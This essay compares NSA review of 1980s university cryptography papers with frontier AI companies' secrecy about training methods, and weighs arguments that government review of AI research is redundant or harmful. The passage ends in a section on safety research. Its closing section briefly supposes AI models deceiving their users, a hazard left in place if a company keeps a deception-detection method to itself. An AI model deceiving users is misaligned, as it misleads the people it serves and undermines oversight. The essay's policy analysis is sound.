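# Government review of university papers and company secrecy: 1980s cryptography and frontier AI compared

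## Two ways a research result stays unpublished

Scientists usually publish their results so that others can check and build on them, but a government may object because it fears a result would help a hostile state, or an employer may object because it would help competitors. Around 1980 the US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own communications, asked university cryptographers to show it their papers before publication. Cryptography is the study of how to encode information so that only the holder of a key can read it. Today the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems withhold many of their methods, mostly for profit and without instruction from any government. Barnett and Scher (2025) observe in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the techniques behind AI progress increasingly go unpublished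 because of commercial interests. The paper is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to advanced AI development.

A professor who agrees to hold back a paper gives up the credit for it and usually has no other use for the result. When an AI company forbids a researcher to publish a method, the company uses it in its next model and profits from it for as long as rivals lack it. The NSA had to persuade authors who wanted to publish, whereas a government that asked an AI company to keep its training methods secret would mostly be asking it to do what it already does.

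Companies already keep some AI methods secret, so it is unclear what a government restriction on publishing them would add. It is also unclear which agency could enforce the restriction, or how. Company secrecy and state secrecy rest on separate bodies of law, which differ in who decides that something is secret and whom that decision binds.

### Methods and models

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. A model that qualified two years ago may no longer qualify.

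Two kinds of asset at a frontier company matter here. *Model weights* are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever holds the file can run the model. An *algorithmic insight* is a technique or piece of design know-how that makes AI systems better or cheaper to build. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), excludes weights, raw datasets, computing power and general public knowledge from its definition of an insight. The remaining insights span the whole life of a model. Some concern the design of the model and its training, such as the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Others apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts a model according to people's judgments of its answers. Others make a finished model cheaper to run, for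 instance by storing its weights at lower numerical precision. The inventors of the transformer and RLHF, many of whom worked at companies, published both.

Insights are worth stealing because they can substitute for hardware. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, across language models evaluated from 2012 to 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. At that rate, a training run that needed 1,000 chips in January would need roughly 350 the following January to produce a model of the same quality in the same time. Over the same years, developers also increased the computation used in frontier training runs about fivefold annually, and the two gains multiply.

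A thief who takes weights gets a working model at once, while a stolen insight helps him build models only if he also has the chips, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate this with RLHF. An adversary who had learned the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language model it trained from then on. A stolen insight is therefore worth a great deal to a well-funded foreign laboratory and rather little to a small criminal group, though the group might still sell it.

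Insights are also harder to guard than weights. A company can keep weights on a few secured servers, but a training method exists in code, internal documents, chat messages and the memory of everyone who has worked on it. A valuable method can also be short. Participants in the RAND team's workshop thought that an idea as important as the transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. The two categories overlap a little, since someone who obtains the weights can sometimes work out part of the training method.

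### The legal terms

A *trade secret* is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret. The owner decides what to protect without needing an official's approval. Most unpublished training methods at AI companies are trade secrets, or would be if the company had to defend them in court.

*Classification* is a formal government decision that disclosing certain information would damage national security, and it limits access to people the government has cleared. *Restricted Data*, by contrast, covers nuclear weapons information and some related information, which the Atomic Energy Act treats as secret from the moment anyone creates it. A physicist with no government ties could therefore, in principle, write a secret document at home. Lawyers call this the "born secret" doctrine, and Barnett and Scher list it among the precedents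 that researchers should study for AI.

A *secrecy order*, under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, forbids a patent applicant to disclose the invention. It applies only to people who apply for patents, so it does not cover a method that a company keeps as a trade secret without applying for one. *Export controls* require a licence to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad or, in some cases, to share them with foreign nationals at home. The rule on sharing at home matters to AI laboratories because they employ researchers from many countries.

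*Prior restraint* is a government ban on speech before it is spoken or published, and US courts presume such bans to be unconstitutional. The term does not cover a company that holds its staff to a confidentiality agreement, because the company, not the government, is forbidding the speech. An employer can therefore block publication by contract without having to overcome that presumption, as an agency would.

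*Prepublication review* means submitting a paper to a government agency before publication so that the agency can ask for changes, delay or suppression. The government may request submission, as it did with the cryptographers, or require it. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), many government employees agree, as a condition of access to classified information, to submit any public statement related to their government work. That agreement gives the government power over them that it does not have over a professor or company scientist who never sought clearance.

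### Whether any US rule requires review of AI papers

As of early December 2026, no US rule appears to require AI researchers at universities or companies to submit papers to the government before publishing them. General restrictions on publishing still apply to AI papers. The Atomic Energy Act would cover an AI paper that contained nuclear weapons design information, and a researcher who holds a security clearance keeps the duties that came with it.

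Federal officials examine some AI research and products. According to Military Times' *After watchdog slams understaffing, AI to vet Pentagon-backed professors’ China ties* (2026), the Pentagon plans to use software to vet the academics it funds, after an inspector general found that nobody was properly checking the disclosures behind more than 27,000 research awards. The vetting covers foreign money and affiliations, not manuscripts. The Pentagon calls the work fundamental research, meaning that researchers may publish it.

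For companies, the closest equivalent is a review of models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which an NSA-led group develops a framework for developers to give the government access to their models for up to thirty days before release. An agency can test what a model can do without learning how the company built it. The government had not released the framework when Conner (2026) wrote about it in *The Many Open Questions* in October, so outsiders could not establish its exact scope, and it may also cover some technical documents.

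On 3 December 2026 the New York Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the NSA had asked two leading AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. According to Faisal (2026), *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the report. If the account is right, the NSA went further than it had with the professors, whom it had asked only to show it their results.

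### Keeping a method from spreading, and stopping its use

A restriction on spread limits who learns a method, while a restriction on use limits what anyone, including its discoverers, may do with it.

Suppose a company finds a way to train models with half the usual computation. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals gain nothing, and the company can use the saved computation to train a more capable model. If a government then bans publication of the method, the company can keep training with it, and its lead may last longer because its staff can no longer reveal the method at a conference. A ban on use would stop the company from using the method too.

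Trade secrecy, classification, secrecy orders, prepublication review and export controls all mainly limit the spread of research rather than the research itself. The line can blur in practice with export controls, however. De Mooy mentions a 2026 export control order that led to a nineteen-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models. The kind of restriction people want depends on the danger they have in mind. Someone who worries that a foreign state will catch up wants to limit spread. A publication ban doesn't help someone who worries about what the leading companies will build, and it may even shelter that work from outside scrutiny.

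The cryptography dispute of late 2026 involved both restrictions, though the results were AI systems' findings about ciphers, not algorithmic insights in the sense defined above. According to The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, limited the research itself by telling staff to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption* adds that OpenAI continued its cryptography work but moved its research on breaking encryption to a "need to know" basis, which limits its spread inside the company. OpenAI had not publicly confirmed the instruction.

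Anthropic had outsiders look at its research before publishing it. Its unreleased models had produced results about lattice cryptography, a leading family of encryption methods meant to withstand future quantum computers. On 16 November it shared them with independent cryptographers, whose *Cryptography Incident Review Group* (CIRG) issued its assessment two weeks later. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that, against the current US standards, the new attack needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, although improvements are likely. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that Anthropic also showed the results to the US government before publishing. The NSA had wanted to see the professors' papers in advance too, and no known rule required Anthropic to show the government its work.

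A company that finds an attack on a cipher and keeps it secret can still have it stolen, a risk that CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* raises about any such algorithm the laboratories discover. A company that chooses not to look for attacks avoids that risk, but somebody else may find one first, and outsiders can download and run some of OpenAI's own models, as Free Press Journal notes. Keeping a training method secret also works only until another group arrives at the idea independently, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take.

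### Four views of government restriction

People who accept most of these facts still disagree about what the government should do. Some think government review is redundant, because companies already withhold the methods that matter and a reviewer would see only what they had decided to publish. Some think it is harmful, because it would delay or discourage the open research that finds errors, trains new scientists and lets people outside the companies study AI at all. Others think government restriction is needed to prevent theft, because secrecy designed to keep out competitors may not keep out a foreign intelligence service. Some want to restrict the research itself, because a method that nobody else learns can still help its owner build a dangerous system.

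Some of these positions are compatible. A critic can hold that review is redundant for companies and harmful for universities, where authors still want to publish. The two complaints are harder to combine when they concern the same papers, because a review that finds nothing to suppress does harm only through delay and expense. Prepublication review examines what authors have chosen to release, not the unreleased work a spy wants, so anyone who relies on the argument from theft has to ask for more than review, such as security requirements or staff vetting. Barnett and Scher combine two of the positions. They think that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of high-risk methods, and they regard an internationally enforced halt on frontier development as the most credible way to avoid human extinction.

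## What the NSA asked of university cryptographers

The NSA had American cryptography almost to itself until about 1970. Boak (1981), in *A History of U.S. Communications Security*, a set of classified lectures for newcomers to the agency, explains that a few American companies then saw a market for encryption machines, and computer makers and their customers began to worry about the security of their data. Academics also took an interest, and in 1976 Martin Hellman of Stanford University and his student Whitfield Diffie published the idea of public-key cryptography. Before then, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a secret key in advance, and governments ran secure systems to deliver such keys. In Diffie and Hellman's scheme, each person publishes one key, which anybody can use to encode a message to them, and keeps secret the matching key that decodes it. In 1977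 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised a practical system of this kind, named RSA after their initials.

Part of the government wanted to contain the MIT work, but other parts had funded it. Johnson (1998) notes in *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989*, an in-house history that the NSA declassified in 2007, that the money came from the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Office of Naval Research.

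Wallerstein (1982), a consultant to a panel of the National Academies, explains in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* that the NSA worried foreign governments would adopt ciphers it could not break, or would learn from the open literature that their existing ciphers were weak. It also feared that published work might help somebody attack American codes. These worries were greater because codes stay in use for a long time. In 1982 the government still used some encoding machines from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was working on new ones meant to last until 2030. Boak thought academics were likely to end up educating the countries whose messages the NSA read. He thought they might also find an attack on an American system, but that this was less likely.

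### A letter and two secrecy orders

In July 1977, just as Admiral Bobby Inman became the NSA's director, an NSA employee named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium on cryptography at Cornell University. Meyer pointed out that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for weapons, also covered cryptographic systems. He argued that many of the papers needed government approval before publication, and that without it the authors and the IEEE risked prosecution. He wrote on plain paper and gave only his home address, but Deborah Shapley, a journalist at *Science*, found out that he worked for the NSA.

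The IEEE went ahead with the conference. Pierce (1984) reports in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* that Stanford's lawyers told one graduate student the university might not pay for his legal defence, though it would pay for a professor's, so his adviser presented the paper. The government took no action against anyone.

A Senate committee later found that Meyer had acted on his own. Johnson agrees, but adds that NSA officials were already considering whether they could use ITAR to stop publication and that Meyer had been pressing the idea inside the agency. The NSA disowned the letter, but in 1980 it still told a group of university representatives that ITAR gave the government power over cryptography papers, although Justice Department lawyers had advised two years earlier that this use of the rules was unconstitutional.

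The secrecy orders came in the spring of 1978. A foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin had applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the Milwaukee campus. On 21 April Davida received an order, requested by the NSA, that forbade him to disclose the principles of the device to anyone but federal agents. If he disobeyed, he could face two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order gave no reasons or end date and did not explain how he could appeal.

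Davida could hardly have complied fully with the order. He told a House subcommittee that he first heard of it by telephone, and that several students waiting to see him overheard the call. His department might have sent his technical report to anyone who asked, and he had put some of the material into a grant proposal. The order required him to name the people he had sent the report to. The House Committee on Government Operations printed his testimony in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), alongside the case of three Seattle inventors who had applied for a patent on an inexpensive scrambler for private radio and telephone conversations. The NSA obtained an order against them at about the same time.

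After protests and wide press coverage, the Patent Office withdrew both orders within months, Davida's in June and the Seattle inventors' in October. Inman said the Davida order was a bureaucratic error by middle managers, because the material had already appeared in the open literature. He had approved the Seattle order himself after his own reviewers disagreed, on the principle that he should err on the side of national security when in doubt. He also remarked that the controversy had greatly improved the scrambler's sales prospects.

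Inman said that Davida would have faced "no question of a secrecy order" had he published in academic journals. He was right about the law. Oddly, a professor could publish a cipher freely but could go to prison for discussing it after trying to patent it. The House committee saw that the law fell hardest on inventors outside defence. In 1979 the Patent Office issued 43 orders on applications that arrived without classification markings, whereas most of the several thousand orders in force covered work by the government or its contractors, who knew in advance which agency wanted the secrecy.

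### The grant proposals

The NSA had more opportunity to influence government-funded research. In 1975 the question arose whether it alone could legally fund cryptography research. Pierce says the agency made this claim in an attempt to stop all NSF grants in the field, while Wallerstein records only that an NSF grantee asked about it. NSF lawyers found no basis for the claim. In the spring of 1977 two NSA officials, one of them Boak, visited the NSF. The NSF agreed to send them cryptography proposals for comment but would not accept a recommendation against funding unless it came with reasons.

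In July and August 1980 Inman wrote to the NSF about proposals from Adleman and Rivest. According to Wallerstein, the NSA had decided that openly publishing the probable results would seriously damage national security, and it suggested that both men approach the agency for support. Inman told *Science*, more mildly, that the NSA was ready to start funding research of its own and that these two proposals looked like good ones to begin with. Both explanations may be true, since an agency that funds research has more say over what happens to the results.

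Adleman learned of this on 14 August, when an NSF official telephoned to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal. When asked why, the official called it an "interagency matter." Inman called the next day to offer NSA money, and Adleman turned it down. Adleman wanted to know what would happen if the agency decided to classify his work and he refused, and he suspected that it could cut off his funds without due process.

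The White House eventually decided that both agencies would continue to fund cryptography. The NSF approved Adleman's grant on 9 December 1980 with a new condition. He had to tell the NSF at once about any results that might require classification, and he could not publish or circulate them until it had finished reviewing them or sixty days had passed since it received them. If the government classified the results, he had to help secure all related notes and papers. The NSF had no power to classify anything, so in practice it would pass the material to an agency that did.

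MIT, where Rivest worked, objected to this wording when his grant came up, saying that it conflicted with the university's own policy on cryptographic research. MIT also thought the condition unnecessary, because it already sent all its cryptography results to the NSA when it sent them to other specialists for technical comment. The two sides negotiated new wording, and Rivest got his grant in September 1981, more than a year after Inman's letters. MIT was willing to show the NSA its papers, but it would not accept a general duty to wait for an answer. The clause also relied heavily on researchers to recognise that their own results might be secret, normally without access to the classified knowledge they would need to judge this.

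### How the voluntary system worked

Inman first turned to legislation to address the wider controversy. The NSA's legal chief, Daniel Silver, drafted a bill for a US Cryptologic Board that could have restricted sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with offenders facing a five-year prison term. Some officials preferred to do nothing, since a public argument might prompt other countries to buy better ciphers. Johnson found no evidence that anyone seriously considered the bill. In its unclassified summary *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard*, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had separately urged Congress to clarify the government's role in public cryptography. Pierce was still proposing a statute in 1984.

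Inman also tried talking to the universities. By Johnson's account, he visited Berkeley and spent an hour in a "dialogue of the deaf" with hostile professors, until the vice chancellor, Michael Heyman, asked his colleagues how they would deal with the problem if the admiral were telling the truth. The faculty wanted a broker that both sides trusted, and the NSF's director suggested the American Council on Education, an association of universities and colleges. In 1980 the council set up the Public Cryptography Study Group with NSF money. Its nine members included university administrators, the NSA's general counsel, and mathematicians and computer scientists nominated by professional societies.

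The group first considered a compulsory scheme, backed by the NSA, that would have required authors to submit every paper on cryptography, as the agency defined the subject, before publication. The members rejected it. None had sought a security clearance, and they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed. They also expected researchers to cooperate more readily if they were not forced to.

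The group proposed a trial in which the NSA would consult the technical societies and decide which research areas to cover. It would then invite authors in those areas to send it their manuscripts when they submitted them to a journal. NSA staff would promptly return each manuscript with any changes, deletions or delays they wanted, and explain their reasons "to the extent feasible." An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser the other three. Authors and journals could decline to take part, and those who did take part could ignore the recommendations of the NSA or the committee.

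The phrase about feasibility reflected a real difficulty, because the reason for a deletion can be as sensitive as the passage itself. If the NSA tells an author that a method would break a certain kind of cipher, it confirms that the method works. Boak refused to say, even in a classified lecture, whether the agency could break the government's own encryption standard. He reasoned that either answer would help opponents judge the agency's abilities, since a yes would reveal the least it could do and a no the most. An author might therefore receive a request with little explanation and have to decide whether to trust it.

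Davida was the only member to vote against the plan, and he wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems, so a rule aimed at such knowledge would also restrict basic research. He also feared that a voluntary system would be the first step toward a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as proof that controls were necessary. Hellman, who had publicly accused the agency of weakening the encryption standard, voted in favour. After speaking privately with Inman, he had come to accept that the government had a legitimate interest in the matter.

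### What the reviews found

When Wallerstein wrote in 1982, about 46 papers had gone through the procedure. The NSA thought that two of them had implications for national security, and in both cases the agency and the authors settled the matter to everyone's satisfaction. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the agency made only a few requests for changes over the years, with no sign of a lasting chill on academic research. Johnson gives a similar account and adds that the NSA once helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked the agency.

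Pierce reached the opposite verdict in 1984, calling the system a failure. He quoted James Bamford, author of the 1982 book *The Puzzle Palace*, who wrote that the researchers for whom the group designed it had "all but officially ignored" it. The submission figures don't support this. Wallerstein puts the field's output at fewer than 100 papers a year, so even if the 46 papers came in over two full years, the NSA saw about a quarter of what the field produced, and possibly more. That share may not be a good measure of researchers' willingness to submit papers, because MIT sent its papers in routinely and may account for many of the 46.

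Pierce cites a report that one scientist turned down an NSF grant because he feared that the NSA would control his funding and research. A count of reviewed papers leaves out work that scientists chose not to do, and neither Wallerstein nor the National Research Council tries to estimate how much of it there was. The surviving record shows little harm to research from the reviews.

It is harder to say whether the reviews did any good. The NSA disliked the precedent set by a voluntary arrangement and saw a danger in reading papers at the same time as the journals did. It most feared a "blockbuster," a paper reporting a radical breakthrough, and expected one to become more likely as more researchers entered the field. By the time an NSA reader recognised such a paper, referees and colleagues would already have copies. The system therefore worked best on papers that needed only a few changed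 sentences. If the government wanted to suppress a discovery altogether, it had to rely on the goodwill of the discoverer and everyone who had been shown the work.

Wallerstein also warned against assuming that the system would work elsewhere. He named four features that made cryptography special, although he counted the two about size as one:

- Only a few dozen people did research in the field, and most of them were working colleagues.
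- They published fewer than 100 papers a year.
- The interested agency was technically competent, because it used cryptography in its own work.
- Papers that would interfere with the agency's mission were rare.

He wrote that other areas of science lacked these features, which made it much harder for the government to judge how any one paper would affect national security. In cryptography, these features let a handful of NSA specialists read every paper submitted and ask for a small change where less expert reviewers might have asked for a ban. Because the specialists seldom asked for changes, researchers had little reason to stop submitting papers. An agency that wanted to review AI papers would have to determine how many of these conditions hold today.

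### From the Corson report to the 1985 directive

Wallerstein's account is an appendix to *Scientific Communication and National Security*, usually called the Corson report after the panel's chair, former Cornell president Dale Corson. The panel examined the leakage of American research to the Soviet Union across all of science. According to the National Research Council's summary, the panel concluded that a policy of security through secrecy would chill scientific activity and eventually weaken American technology enough to harm national security.

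The panel still allowed review of a narrow class of government-funded work that was sensitive but unclassified. Researchers doing this work could send a manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have sixty days to ask for modifications. The university would keep the right to publish. This arrangement kept the time limit from Adleman's grant and the freedom to refuse from the Study Group's plan.

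In September 1985 President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which set a general policy that the results of federally funded fundamental research should remain unrestricted to the maximum extent possible. Where national security required control, the government was to use classification. Agencies could not otherwise restrict the conduct or reporting of such research unless a statute provided for it. An official who thought a university project dangerous therefore had to classify it formally, and could not write an informal limit on publication into the grant.

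NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, as distinct from proprietary research, whose results their owners ordinarily restrict. The strongest federal statement in favour of open publication therefore protects a professor with a grant but not an engineer whose employer wants to keep the work secret.

The cryptographers' system continued alongside the new policy. The Study Group had planned it as a two-year experiment, but it was still in effect when the National Research Council wrote about it in 1996, and by then nobody seems to have thought it worth opposing.

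### Two companies that were asked to keep quiet

Boak told his audience in 1981 that commercial vendors of encryption were "not our biggest problem." He said that export controls covered their equipment and that companies usually had no interest in publishing details of their codebreaking. The NSA put its effort into the universities because the universities published. His account supports the contrast between professors who wanted to publish and companies that kept quiet anyway, but two cases complicate it.

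IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the government adopted in 1977 to protect its unclassified data. IBM did much of the design work jointly with the NSA. Johnson writes that the agency gave Walter Tuchman, who led the IBM group, a security clearance and brought him in to work on the cipher. The key shrank from 128 bits in an early IBM version to 56. Each bit removed halves the number of keys an attacker must try, so academics suspected that the NSA had weakened the cipher to make it easier to break. They also suspected a hidden trapdoor, because IBM never published the reasons for its choice of S-boxes, the small lookup tables a cipher uses to replace one group of bits with another. The Senate committee found that the NSA had convinced IBM that the shorter key was sufficient and had indirectly helped with the S-boxes, but had not tampered with the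 design.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the IBM design team, explained the secrecy in a 1994 article on the strength of DES in the *IBM Journal of Research and Development*. By 1974 the team knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and observes how the difference passes through the cipher. Output differences that appear more often than expected by chance reveal information about the key. IBM chose its S-boxes to resist this attack. After discussions with the NSA, it decided not to publish the criteria behind them, because they would have revealed the attack, which worked against many other ciphers, and so reduced the United States' advantage over other countries.

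Eli Biham and Shamir, working in Israel, discovered the attack independently and published it around 1990. They found DES unusually resistant to it. The National Research Council attributes at least part of that resistance to changes the NSA suggested, whereas Coppersmith credits IBM's designers. Outsiders cannot easily reconcile the two accounts. The technique stayed out of the open literature for about sixteen years.

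IBM would probably have kept some of this secret without government advice, since neither it nor its competitors usually published attacks on ciphers. But it also had a commercial reason to explain the S-boxes, because DES was a public standard and customers had read that it might contain a trapdoor. IBM accepted the suspicion rather than explain them. The government gave it a motive it did not have commercially, which was concern about how disclosure would affect ciphers that IBM neither made nor sold, including foreign ones that the NSA might want to read. For Tuchman, the clearance may also have added a legal duty. This is the best documented example of the government adding to a company's secrecy, and it did so through advice and access to classified knowledge, without a formal ban.

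In the second case, in 1989, Ralph Merkle, one of the inventors of public-key cryptography, worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto and had written a paper on ciphers designed to run quickly in ordinary software. Xerox was ready to publish the paper and showed it to the NSA, which asked it not to publish. Xerox agreed, although by most accounts it had no legal obligation to do so. Merkle's position was similar to Davida's and Adleman's, except that his employer could decide for him whether to publish. A large firm that sells to the government and needs export licences has reasons to stay on good terms with it that a tenured professor does not.

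The request changed Xerox's decision but did not keep the paper secret. Copies had already gone to reviewers, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer and campaigner for open cryptography, who posted the paper on the internet that summer. Merkle presented the ciphers at a conference the following year, and Xerox patented them. The NSA had complained in 1982 that its review ran at the same time as the ordinary scientific review, and that overlap is how it lost control of the Xerox paper.

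## The case against government review of AI research

Some critics call government review of AI papers redundant, and others call it harmful. These arguments rely on different premises, so rebutting one may not rebut the other.

### The redundancy argument

No well-known writer seems to have made the redundancy argument in full. Its central premise, that companies already withhold many of their methods for profit, is easy to find, but often in the work of people whose goal isn't less regulation. Barnett and Scher favour a halt to frontier development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called for public spending on academic computing and warned that without it a few actors would hold "a bunch of insights that are hard to publish," as Albergotti reported in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation* (2024).

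A critic who turned these observations against prepublication review would argue roughly as follows:

1. The methods that would most help a foreign state or a dangerous project are those that make frontier models better or cheaper to build.
2. A few companies find most of these methods, because few others can afford to test them at full scale.
3. The companies already keep them secret, because rivals would use them.
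4. Prepublication review reaches only what an author wants to publish.
5. Review would therefore find little of importance in company papers, and its burden would fall mainly on university researchers, who matter least to the danger.

The second premise depends on the cost of experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites industry practitioners who say that many ideas work well in small experiments but fail in large ones. Some of the most consequential methods also bring a different benefit at large scale than at small. Researchers often cannot tell whether an idea matters until someone tries it in an expensive training run, which usually only a company can afford.

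A critic could support the third premise with the companies' own statements. Richard Socher, who runs the AI company You.com, said in *Publish or profit* (Hemmadi, 2024) that all the major laboratories published all the time until ChatGPT showed how much money they could make by selling models. ServiceNow, a business software firm, said it was less likely to publish about technology it was building into products. When it did publish, it replaced its own datasets with public ones. The laboratory Cohere held back some performance improvements for both safety and commercial reasons.

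If an agency asked a frontier company for every manuscript it planned to publish, it might receive a safety evaluation, a new benchmark and a product description from which the company's lawyers had already removed the training method. But it would receive a doctoral student's thesis chapter in full, because the student has no reason to leave anything out.

Some advocates of much tougher controls concede part of this. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would ban several categories of AI research. It acknowledges in its notes that such a ban is difficult when the know-how has already spread through the private sector, and suggests that domestic restrictions could start with the publication and funding of research. A redundancy critic would answer that this is the wrong place to start,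 because professors depend on grants and publications far more than the leading companies do.

Scher's later paper lists 28 ways to check whether people are obeying a ban on research. Twelve apply to organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors, and he ranks prepublication review eighth among these. Every measure above it examines something other than finished papers, such as code, employees' computers or research plans. The ranking is an informal judgment of costs and benefits and assumes that an international halt is already in force, but it fits the critic's view that the important work is in unpublished material.

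The argument could become stronger if AI systems could do AI research themselves. According to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might lose the ability to restrain AI, restrictions aimed at human researchers would then become far less effective. A company's AI systems have no academic reputation to build and no need to publish.

### Replies to the redundancy argument

The strongest reply is to the second premise. Scher cites a 2025 study by Barnett of the innovations used in two well-known language models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of those innovations with less computing capacity than eight H100s, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. Few consumers own that much hardware, but a university department might, and Scher knows of no way to detect every cluster of that size. If small groups can find methods that end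 up in leading models, some will first appear in papers that researchers want to publish, and a review could catch them.

This reply is good but incomplete. Barnett's figure measures how much computing the experiments needed, not how many of the experimenters worked at universities. An academic may also publish a promising idea without knowing whether it works at scale. The government reviewer would not know either, unless a company that had tried it privately was willing to tell him. The NSA's reviewers did not depend on outsiders in this way.

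Another reply to the third premise is that companies keep a method secret only while secrecy is profitable, and that may end while the method is still useful to a foreign laboratory. Companies also have reasons to publish. ServiceNow told Hemmadi that its research group helped convince customers and recruits that it was serious about AI. Cohere released a multilingual model and its training data, which thousands of independent researchers had helped to build, and Cohere's commercial products benefited from the work. A government reviewer could ask a company not to publish a method it no longer cared to keep secret, much as the NSA did with IBM.

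Company staff also reveal insights inadvertently, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list conference presentations among the ways this happens. A government reviewer could check the slides but could not control the conversations afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, complains in *Lock Down the Labs*, an essay in *Situational Awareness*, that laboratories measure their security against "random tech startups" when they should measure it against national defence projects. If he is right, company secrecy is inadequate, but the remedy is better security, not a review of manuscripts.

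The redundancy argument is therefore strong against a scheme that relies on reviewing company papers. It is a weaker reason to ignore universities, because it depends on their papers containing little of value to a frontier developer, and Barnett's figure casts doubt on that.

### The harm argument

The second argument has plenty of advocates, although most of them were complaining about company secrecy or about other government controls when they made it. Put together, their case runs like this:

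1. Science advances faster when researchers can read, test and extend each other's results.
2. Review delays some results and suppresses others, and it makes researchers wary of the subjects it covers, so that some will change fields or countries.
3. Outsiders can find the faults in AI systems only if they can learn how the systems work and publish what they discover.
4. Whoever controls publication may have reasons to keep an inconvenient safety finding quiet.
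5. Review would therefore hold back the work that makes AI safer along with the work that makes it more dangerous.

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research arm in 2024, defended the first premise by comparing two kinds of model. Language models developed while the laboratories were still publishing, and open-source versions stayed fairly close to the proprietary ones. Models that handle images and audio as well as text arrived after the laboratories had begun to publish less, and their proprietary versions were far ahead. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence and foreign policy magazine, adds the example of Apple, which observers believed had fallen behind in AI because of its closed approach to research. Apple could have lagged for many other reasons. Hooker's comparison is stronger evidence, but a supporter of restriction could also use it, since it suggests that secrecy slows followers.

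On the second premise, universities worry most about their foreign students and collaborators. US export rules generally exempt fundamental research that scientists intend to publish, so a university can include researchers from countries such as China without a licence. Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities* explains that the exemption holds as long as researchers do not accept restrictions for national security or proprietary reasons. A compulsory review with the power to block publication might count as such a restriction. The university could then need licences for members of its own laboratories even before the reviewer had objected to any paper. A voluntary scheme might leave the exemption intact, so the effect on universities would depend largely on how the review was drafted.

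Military Times reports that some academics fear the Pentagon's automated vetting will repeat the China Initiative, under which the first Trump administration charged dozens of ethnic Chinese scientists and later dropped nearly all the charges. Vetting people differs from reviewing papers, but scientists deciding where to work may not distinguish between them. Even advocates of restriction expect researchers to leave. Scher guesses that if governments made frontier AI research a crime, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level. He calls the estimate speculative, and review is much milder than a criminal ban. Scher sees the fall as a benefit, but a critic of review would see even a small one as a loss.

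The third premise comes from people who study AI systems from outside the companies. In a survey for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026*, 72 per cent of the independent AI researchers who replied named developers' lack of transparency as a major barrier. All of them belonged to the coalition, which campaigns on the subject, so the figure is weak evidence about researchers in general. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies hold the records of how people use their models and how the models fail, and that academics who obtain access through a partnership typically need the company's approval to publish. It concludes that outsiders find it nearly impossible to verify safety claims.

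People other than researchers also rely on this checking. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) mentions patients, parents in custody cases and defendants seeking bail, all of whom may face decisions that an AI model has influenced. Government review could add a second layer of secrecy, since the reviewers might not explain their decisions or even publish their criteria. For example, the framework for the federal model review that Conner described in October was not public.

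### Safety research behind closed doors

The fourth premise has led to a debate about whether AI companies publish their safety findings. Strauss and colleagues argue that the people best placed to see the harms of a deployed product have economic and reputational reasons to play them down. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a post on an online forum for AI safety researchers, calls the worst form of withholding "safety hoarding," in which a company keeps a useful safety result to itself for commercial advantage. For example, if a company found a cheap way to detect deception in its models and kept it secret, rivals would go on releasing models that might deceive their users, and outside researchers might spend years rediscovering the method.

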